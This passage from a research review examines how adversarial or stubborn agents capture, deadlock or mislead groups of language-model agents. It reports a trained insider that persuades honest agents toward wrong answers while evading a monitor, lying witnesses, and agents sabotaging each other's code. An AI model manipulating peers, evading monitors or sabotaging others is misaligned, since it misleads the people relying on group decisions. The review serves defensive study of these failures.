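where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27.

The equation also gives the group's tipping point, the number of stubborn agents at which its existing majority can no longer sustain itself. Below that number, the stubborn agents win over only a few others. Just above it, nearly everyone changes sides. The table shows tipping points calculated for some illustrative values, assuming a group large enough that chance matters little.

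| Conformity (β) | Preference (*h*) | Stubborn agents needed per 50 others to tip the group against its preference | After they leave | Stubborn agents needed per 50 others to tip it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 10 | The flip lasts | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 15 | The flip lasts | 6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 22 | The flip lasts | 12 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 27 | The group returns | None |

Stronger conformity makes the group harder to capture, because its members follow each other as well as the attackers, but it also makes the group harder to rescue once captured.

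De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and *h* for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs met the conditions for a lasting flip with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini 2.5 model, and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Most of the pairs were political and a few were trivial, such as pizza versus pasta, so a captured group usually abandons its model's default preference rather than a correct answer. Rewording the prompt could also change whether a particular pair met the conditions.

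Restarting reviewers from a clean state would not undo a flip like this. These agents in effect started fresh at every step, but the attack's influence persisted through the list of current opinions.

### Overturning a convention

Agents that work together also need conventions, such as which label to put on a serious flaw. Any label will do as long as they all use the same one. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a word and score points if the words match. The agents remember only their last few rounds. Once a group has settled on one word, the researchers add stubborn agents that always use another.

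In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) cite a laboratory experiment with people that put the tipping point at 25%, and theoretical models that put it between 10% and 40%. They found no single figure for language models. They calculated the tipping point for every pair among eight words, using a mathematical model of very large populations that they checked against simulations. With one DeepSeek model, stubborn agents making up 3% of the population were enough to replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Another word was replaced without any stubborn agents, and no number of stubborn agents could bring it back.

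A group that resists a direct change may still switch if stubborn agents first move it to an intermediate word that is easier to replace with the one they want. Flint and colleagues found cases where this reduced the number of stubborn agents needed, and others where it allowed a change that was otherwise impossible. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word took less total effort than the direct change, but a project that tests its agents against only one rival convention could still overestimate how secure they are.

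Attackers cannot always control the result. When a third word was available and the stubborn agents withdrew early, the third word took over in 3% to 13% of cases.

The tipping point also depends on where the stubborn agents are in the network. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing the naming game, each talking only to its neighbours. Each agent followed a pattern of responses recorded from one of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median tipping point was 3% when the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. On a network with more evenly distributed connections, the figures were 6%, 13% and 15%, in the same order.

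The results behind these medians differed widely between models and words. In Llama populations where every agent could talk to every other, stubborn agents had to make up a median of 24% of the group to displace the word it tended to prefer, but only about 0.2% to displace the other word. A few conventions collapsed without any stubborn agents.

Passaro and colleagues' results need not conflict with Dhayalkar's title, because they and Dhayalkar tested different things. Dhayalkar varied how densely a whole network was connected and found that density barely predicted the population's final average view. Passaro and colleagues compared stubborn agents in central positions with stubborn agents elsewhere, which Dhayalkar did not do. Their result agrees with Abedini and colleagues' finding that an attacker at the centre of a star network did far more damage than one at its edge.

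### One persuasive insider

Ju and colleagues trained an insider that could both stop a group agreeing and capture it. They placed it among three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B and trained a separate version for each of the two kinds of task they gave the group.

In the first task, the honest agents had ten rounds to agree on a number between 0 and 20. They succeeded in 45.8% of games without an attack and in 14.0% with the trained insider. Much cruder attacks also lowered the rate, to 30.4% when the insider named random numbers and to 24.4% when it always chose the end of the range farthest from the others. An attacker therefore needs little skill to keep a group from agreeing on a number.

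Two of the defences described earlier did not solve this problem. Without an attack, confidence-weighted voting raised the share of games in which the honest agents agreed to 71.5%, but the insider still reduced it to 13.8%. Self-Anchored Consensus lowered the share to 25.1% even without an attack.

In the second task, the group debated multiple-choice questions and the insider always defended the same wrong option. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. In more than two thirds of the debates, most of the honest agents chose the insider's option and a separate monitoring model failed to identify the insider.

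An untrained model in the same role, with the same fixed answers, lowered accuracy only to 61.0%. Both insiders were equally stubborn, so the difference came from what they wrote. The trained insider had learned to present convincing derivations and sometimes to claim that the group had already agreed with it. Tipping points and quorum rules depend on the number of agents, so they offer little protection against persuasion.

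Ju and colleagues also trained the honest agents to resist, by rewarding each agent for giving the same answer in a debate with an attacker as it had given without one. Accuracy under attack rose to 68.8%, almost the level without an attack. The training also protected against a different persuasive model, but they did not let the original attacker adapt to it.

### Sudden and gradual change

Whether a group has a tipping point depends partly on how its members respond to each other. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built agents that cannot tip. Each agent uses a language model to write its statements, but its opinion is a number between 0 and 1 stored outside the model. When the agent hears a statement, a separate call to the model scores how strongly the statement supports one side, and a fixed formula moves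 the agent's number part of the way towards that score.

Suppose that a share *f* of the group is stubborn and stays at 1, while all the other agents hold the same opinion *b*. On average, the others hear *f* + (1 − *f*)*b*. If they move a fraction η of the way towards it, their remaining distance from the stubborn agents shrinks in each round by the factor

1 − η*f*

With η = 0.1 and a starting opinion of 0, the other agents reach 0.18 after twenty rounds if 10% of the group is stubborn, 0.33 if 20% is, 0.46 if 30% is and 0.56 if 40% is. Each additional stubborn agent moves them a little further, with no threshold at which their opinions suddenly shift. Akbar and colleagues' agents also keep some weight on their starting opinion, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which makes the shift smaller but still gradual.

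The researchers confirmed this with groups of twenty agents running on four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As they raised the stubborn share from 5% to 40%, the majority's average opinion rose smoothly on every model. Because they had imposed the formula, the result describes only groups that follow such a rule. De Marzo and colleagues instead let the models respond freely and found an S-shaped curve, in which a few extra votes near an even split changed the agents' answers a great deal. A group can tip only if its agents respond this way.

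Voting can turn a gradual shift in opinion into a sudden change in the result. If each agent in the calculation above voted for the side it considered more likely, none of the non-stubborn agents would change their vote when 30% of the group was stubborn, but all of them would at 40%. A project that records only verdicts might not detect the shift until the result changes.

### Why some groups deadlock and others flip

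The type of choice explains much of the difference between the experiments. Berdoz and colleagues' agents all had to choose exactly the same number from 51 options, so an attacker could prevent agreement by keeping them even slightly apart. With only two options, every agent that leaves the honest side adds a vote to the attacker's, though the group can still end up divided.

The outcome also depends on whether the group already agrees at the start. The agents in the number games began with scattered numbers and had to build an agreement, a process that is easy to disrupt. In the convention experiments, everyone began with the same word. Pressure to match the others kept that word in place until enough agents had switched, and then the same pressure spread the new one.

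Agents also have no reason to resist when the choice is arbitrary. In the naming game, an agent scores points by matching its partner, so adopting the stubborn agents' word makes sense once enough partners use it. On a factual question, an honest agent can rely on something other than its peers. Ju and colleagues' trained insider overcame this with arguments, but the untrained one mostly did not.

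Results also vary by model. GPT-5 mini could be lastingly flipped on about half as many pairs of opinions as Gemma 3 27B. When Ju and colleagues tried their insider on other models in the number task, it had no effect on Gemma-3 12B, one of the six.

In the review of the login change, the reviewers choose between two options and the honest ones start almost evenly split, both of which favour capture. But the answer can be checked, which gives the four reviewers that found the flaw a reason to hold out. As long as they do, the attackers can't get more than a deadlock.

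### Correcting a group that is already wrong

Deadlock does little damage when it only delays a new decision. In the vote on withdrawing the flawed login change, the group has already made the wrong decision, so an attacker that blocks the vote keeps that change in place. Lowering the quorum from ten to seven would stop a single agent from blocking the withdrawal, but it would not help if the honest reviewers failed to vote together.

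De Marzo and colleagues tested this kind of correction. For each of their nine models, they took 20 random pairs of opinions and started groups with no stubborn agents and 95% of the agents supporting the side the model would not normally choose. Where conformity was strong and the preference weak, as in the conditions above, the groups tended to stay on the initial majority's side. In other conditions, they returned to the model's usual preference. Honest agents can therefore block their own correction by following each other. Unlike the reviewers, who have a failing test, these groups received no new evidence.

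The convention experiments measure how many stubborn agents it takes to change a settled group's convention, and the same numbers apply when those agents promote a better one. In 27 of the conditions that Passaro and colleagues tested, the convention changed only when at least 95% of the population was stubborn. Flint and colleagues suggest that a defender could also use an intermediate convention to lead a group away from a harmful one.

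Dhayalkar's simulations are less encouraging about dissenters who hold firm. His stubborn agents rated every claim 95% likely to be true, so they were right about the true claims, but they moved the average view very little. Even without an attacker, agents in simulations based on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-3 4B ended up believing false claims in 83% and 88% of runs respectively, because small shifts in individual exchanges added up.

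The experiments by Berdoz and colleagues and by Ju and colleagues do not test correction in this sense, because their honest agents start with separate answers rather than a shared mistake. When the test fails, the reviewers have already settled on a wrong answer and receive clear new evidence against it while a stubborn member defends it. None of the experiments in this section tests that situation.

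A project can limit the harm by deciding in advance what happens if the vote fails. For example, it could suspend an accepted change automatically when a test exposes a flaw, and restore it only if seven reviewers agree. An attacker that blocked the vote would then keep the flaw out of the program. But if the attacker could make tests fail, it could use the same rule to keep out sound changes, so the project would have to run the tests where no reviewer could tamper with them.

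## Whether guarding against false agreement silences correct dissent

Automatic checks like these only cover flaws that someone thought to test for. Suppose nine of the ten reviewers see nothing wrong with the login change, but the tenth has noticed that the program accepts expired tokens. A designer worried about liars might make every reviewer harder to persuade, but the tenth reviewer would then have more trouble persuading the other nine. Agents need to resist peers that lie and still listen to a lone peer that is right, and one level of trust may not allow both.

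### Catching a lying scout

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) each cover half of this problem. In the first, a listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot observe, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, for instance how fast traffic is moving on one route, but one of them lies about relevant facts at a fixed rate. Nobody tells the listener that a source may be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a false report eventually contradicts an honest one.

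Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports and ignores contradictions. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts identify it. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally performed closer to an ideal listener that knows who the liar is.

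"Learn who lies" works in this experiment because the other three scouts are honest, so the scout that disagrees with the others is always the liar. If two scouts shared a mistake, the same policy could exclude an honest scout that contradicted them, much as trimming dropped the only correct rating of the login change.

### Facts that only one agent knows

The second experiment used a hidden-profile task, a method from social psychology. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, define it as a task where no member can work out the right decision from its own information, but the group can once its members share what they know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups in such tasks talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew, and chose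 correctly less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options in areas such as hiring or buying property. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and these private facts should have settled the matter in favour of the right option. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

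Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. The right option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the difficulty was in pooling the facts. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting by coin toss would have succeeded 31% of the time. Some groups did worse, presumably because they followed the shared facts.

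These figures do not show where the groups went wrong. An agent may never have shared its private fact, or may have mentioned it once and then dropped it. Or the other agents may have heard the fact but given it too little weight, which is the only one of these failures that more trust would fix.

### One dial or two abilities

The gullible listeners gave too much weight to one bad source, while the groups gave too little to a single well-informed member. Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one failure and worsen the other. It argues that people avoid this by making trust conditional. Courts discount testimony from witnesses who stand to gain but protect a lone witness, and in markets the risk of a bad reputation discourages manipulation. In Anthropic's view, such institutions change people's incentives so that somebody catches and corrects misplaced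 trust, but they don't make anyone a better judge of truth. It adds that AI agents do not yet have an equivalent.

The experiments are consistent with this conclusion but do not test it. They used different tasks, and Anthropic did not vary how trusting any model was. Mythos 5 did best at both tasks, which would be surprising if models differed only in how trusting they were. Models also differ in how well they tell a good report from a bad one, and a model that improves at this can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The claim about adjusting trust therefore makes most sense for a single model whose judgment stays the same. Warning the agents in the number game about attackers had an effect of this kind, since it made honest groups agree less often.

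### Instructions that make agents firmer

A proper test has to change one model's attitude and measure both kinds of mistake. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) did this with 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question alone. It was then told that its peers all agreed on a particular wrong answer if it had been right, or on the right answer if it had been wrong. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model kept, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrected.

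On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, resistance averaged 74.9% and receptivity 59.6%. Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways of reducing conformity, four from earlier research and two of their own. The table shows how many percentage points each one added or removed on MMLU.

| Method | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
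| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five methods require an immediate answer. Their results and the result for no instruction lie close to a straight line, with receptivity decreasing as resistance increases. The same pattern appeared on a set of difficult science questions and on a test of factual recall.

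Anchored Reconsideration is the most relevant to the case for standing firm. The model is instructed to decide on the merits and to abandon its answer only for a reason it can name, which is almost the definition of a steadfast agent. In practice this made the models more stubborn, and they lost more than two points of receptivity for each point of resistance they gained. An agent that must answer at once cannot examine anybody's reasons, so the instruction can only make it favour its own answer.

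Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often each situation arises. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, Reflection improves accuracy only when a unanimous group that contradicts the agent is wrong at least about twice as often as it is right (15.3 divided by 7.9). In the earlier example of four honest, independent peers against one, the four were right almost thirteen times as often as they were wrong. Reflection would make an agent in that group less accurate, and would help only if staged majorities were very common.

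Reasoning first, in which the model works through the question before answering, was the only method that raised both average resistance and average receptivity, though neither gain was statistically significant. In mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can often derive the answer, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Neither changed much in subjects that depend on recall. A derivation gives the model evidence that does not come from its peers, so it can check their answers instead of just trusting its peers more or less. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing a similar pattern across their question sets, and the uncertainty range for the 9.6-point gain is wide, from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

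Their results also complicate the finding that the strongest model did best at both of Anthropic's tasks. Among the 23 models, those that knew more of the answers kept more of their right answers under pressure but tended to accept fewer corrections, so knowing more does not by itself make a model better at recognising when somebody else is right.

### Training in both directions

Training can change more than an instruction can. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had pairs of language models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many right answers it and its continuations contained, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version of the training used only examples of resisting a wrong answer, another used only examples of accepting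 a right one, and a third used equal numbers of both.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is the model's accuracy when a peer tried to talk it out of a right answer. The second is its accuracy when a peer offered a right answer to replace a wrong one.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 66% | 27% / 59% | 55% / 62% |
| Accepting only | 21% / 63% | 28% / 57% | 42% / 66% |
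| Resisting only | 65% / 22% | 55% / 19% | 51% / 14% |
| Both | 53% / 59% | 62% / 60% | 80% / 69% |

Training only for resistance made every model much worse at accepting corrections. The largest model did not become better at resisting either, and in a related test it refused to answer questions after some training runs. Balanced training improved both resistance and acceptance of corrections in the two Llama models, though the smaller one hardly improved on the latter. Mistral lost 6 points on accepting corrections and gained 28 on resistance.

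This goes beyond the trade-off that Hussain and Nielbo found for instructions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the smaller Llama model, after balanced training, would change its answer, mainly from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. The training seems to have taught the model to use what it had already learned, which would not help it reject a lie that it rates as probable or accept a surprising fact that only one peer has. The test dialogues also came from the same process as the training data and never set the model against a majority.

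Rewarding a model only for right answers may not produce the same balance. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) tested models in simulated quiz contests with peers of varying reliability. Reinforcement learning with outcome-based rewards gave the best overall performance but made the models less robust to social influence than before training.

### Adding a different model to the group

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) changed who spoke to the listening agents but not the agents themselves. Three copies of one model debated a question for five rounds. The researchers then replaced one copy with a different model. This newcomer either answered honestly or defended a wrong answer. The table gives the final accuracy of the original model's honest copies. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the highest probability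 that the newcomer is a liar at which including it would still raise expected accuracy.

| Original model and questions | Three copies, no newcomer | Honest newcomer | Lying newcomer | Break-even chance of a liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, simpler arithmetic | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 34% |

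After the first round, the larger Llama model's copies changed 42% of their answers when the newcomer was honest and 44% when it was lying. These rates were similar, so whether changing answers helped or hurt the copies depended on whether the newcomer was honest.

Nilayam and colleagues calculate higher break-even figures of 98%, 88% and 77%. They use the share of changed answers that end up wrong. For the larger Llama model, this share was 89% with no newcomer, 35% with an honest one and 90% with a liar. An honest newcomer therefore lowers the share by 53.9 points, while a liar raises it by only 0.9. They conclude that when a liar replaces an honest newcomer, the group mostly loses the gain it would have had.

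Their measure misses much of the harm because the three copies rarely changed their answers without a newcomer. The liar raised harmful changes from 11% to 40% of all answers, but the share of changes that were harmful stayed about the same. Replacing the honest newcomer with a liar lowers the larger Llama model's final accuracy by 49 points. About 29 of those points are the gain from the honest newcomer, and the other 20 are a drop below the accuracy the copies reached without any newcomer.

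An honest newcomer also seemed to help groups that already contained a liar. With one lying Llama agent, at least one honest agent ended up abandoning the right answer on 30.8% of the questions that all the honest agents had first answered correctly. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest Llama agents, the figure fell to 6.1%. But the 6.1% counts gpt-oss-120b among the honest agents, so part of the improvement may come from its own mathematical ability rather than any help it gave the remaining honest Llama agent.

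### One liar and one honest witness

An agent in a mathematics debate can check a peer's calculation, but it has less evidence to check when the answer depends on what somebody saw. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) used 120 stories in which characters move an object. Five agents each knew part of a story, and together they knew enough to work out where the object ended up. Two of them had seen the last move. In one version all the agents were honest, and in the other, one of these two witnesses lied about the object's final location. All five agents in a group ran on the same model: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

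Yan and colleagues measured how often at least three of the four agents other than that witness chose the true location. The rate was 72.50% when everyone was honest and 14.17% when the witness lied. When the witness lied, about half of the failures were majorities for the false location, and the rest ended without a consensus.

The second witness told the truth in both versions. When the first witness lied, the other three agents referred to the two witnesses about equally often, so the correct report had reached them. But they gave it too little weight, endorsing the liar's location in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25.4%.

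This doesn't necessarily make them gullible. In a third of the stories, the liar described the last real move correctly and then invented a later one. The liar's and the honest witness's accounts can both be true if the object moved again, so an agent with no reason to doubt either witness would accept the invented move. These stories did the most damage. The lying scout was easier to catch because its reports eventually conflicted with the others.

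Removing the liar after it had spoken did not stop its false report from misleading the group. In a further test with GPT-5.5, one witness testified and then left before the discussion. Groups found the true location in 31% of stories after false testimony, compared with 77.5% when the witness left without giving any useful information. The other agents kept repeating the false report among themselves. A project that discovers a compromised reviewer would therefore have to find and withdraw the conclusions that other reviewers drew from that reviewer's messages.

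Yan and colleagues also added three observers that had seen none of the events. When these observers joined the discussion, majorities for the false location became 90% less common, but majorities for the true location also became less common. The observers made the groups more cautious without helping them tell which account was true.

### Dissent that agents keep to themselves

In some groups, the agents with the right answer never state it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this. An agent whose private answer differs from the majority's states the majority's answer instead with probability *c*. An agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*. Agents that state their own answers may reconsider when they see others disagree, and γ measures how much more often this leads them to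 the right answer than away from it.

Suppose that almost everyone starts out wrong. In each round, the small share of agents that privately hold the right answer grows or shrinks by the factor

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

The group can correct itself only if this factor is above 1, which requires

*c* < γ / (γ + *a*)

With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 27% per round if agents hide 30% of their disagreements, but shrinks by 28% if they hide 80%.

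Mansuri and colleagues estimated these quantities for nine language models on hidden-profile tasks by asking each agent for both a private and a public answer. As the theory predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further their rate of hidden dissent rose above their own limit. Instructions to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent and increased the gain, while instructions to value cohesion did the opposite. The pattern also appeared on two other sets of questions but was unclear on a third. In another test, forcing agents to reveal every disagreement improved results for only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public as in private.

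Turning off step-by-step reasoning increased the gain from discussion, whereas Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning helped. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics question alone, but reasoning can't give it a fact that only another agent knows. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models more often adopted the majority's answer privately, and tended to share facts that supported their own choice and withhold those against it. Their agents could post only a recommendation and at most one private clue per round, so freer discussion might have produced different results.

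### Requiring evidence that others can check

A project could make trust conditional by requiring every claim to come with reasons that others can check, as suggested earlier for dissenters.

Hussain and Nielbo's results give this some indirect support. Models abandoned 15.3% of their right answers on MMLU when one peer in an otherwise wrong group gave the right answer, compared with 22.8% when the group was unanimously wrong. Devil's Advocate, which adds a second wrong answer instead, had little effect, so what the dissenter says matters more than the fact of disagreement. But a brief rationale for the wrong answer raised the rate slightly, to 24.9%, so asking for reasons without checking them may also help liars.

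Agents do not always ask for confirmation when they should. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule meetings for professors and students. In one test, an agent falsely claimed that another person's existing commitment had been cancelled. Some agents acted on the claim even after noting that nobody had verified it. In one successful run, the professor's agent instead demanded verification and offered a different time.

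None of these studies tests a rule that requires evidence from everyone. If only dissenters had to provide evidence, a staged majority would win whenever an honest reviewer had a real concern it could not yet prove.

### Collecting private answers first

Collecting answers before the agents talk, as DecentLLMs does, records any correct views but does not stop later pressure from changing them. The models in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' debates answered privately first, but an untrained pair's final accuracy still differed by 8.7 points depending on which model opened the discussion. The opening model was also the first to respond to the other's answer, and a strong model in that position often gave way to a weaker one.

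Private answers also help little when no agent knows enough to be right. In Yan and colleagues' stories, none of the groups had a majority for the true location before the agents heard each other's testimony. Reviewers would therefore have to submit their findings along with their verdicts, including any findings that counted against those verdicts. This might counter the selective sharing that Mansuri and colleagues observed, though they did not test this remedy. *Consilience* proposes a related approach, in which a controller decides during the discussion whether to ask for missing evidence, challenge an unsupported conclusion or stop.

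Answers that agents give separately may not be independent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code.

### Outside checks

Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking something up or running a tool would improve both resistance and receptivity, even where a model can't derive the answer itself, but they did not test this. The medical verifier described earlier eliminated harmful advice, but it had the researchers' own answer key. Yan and colleagues' observers, who had no evidence of their own, reduced false majorities without producing more true ones. An outside check therefore needs its own access to the facts. For the login change, a test with an expired token would provide that access.

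### Appealing to a human

When no check can settle a dispute, the agents can ask a person to decide. Chugh and colleagues give some evidence of how this can go wrong. In one experiment, a professor's agent tried to arrange a group meeting while one participant's agent kept making excuses. The agents booked the meeting in at most 60% of runs in any version, and in some versions they never did. Without the stalling agent, groups led by Claude Opus 4.8 booked it in at least 90% of runs when the lead agent could remember all its conversations together.

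In the successful runs, the professor's agent booked a time before asking the professor whether to postpone. When Opus led and failed, it often left the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor's decision, which was the stalling agent's goal. Chugh and colleagues suggest that agents agree in advance on how many participants are enough and who may authorise a delay, but they did not test this.

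Agents sometimes ask for help unprompted. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about each other. Across the runs, many agents sabotaged the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene.

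Neither study measures whether people then made good decisions or how many appeals one person could handle. An attacker might appeal every decision to wear that person down. The person deciding would need to see the disputed lines and any test results as well as the vote count.
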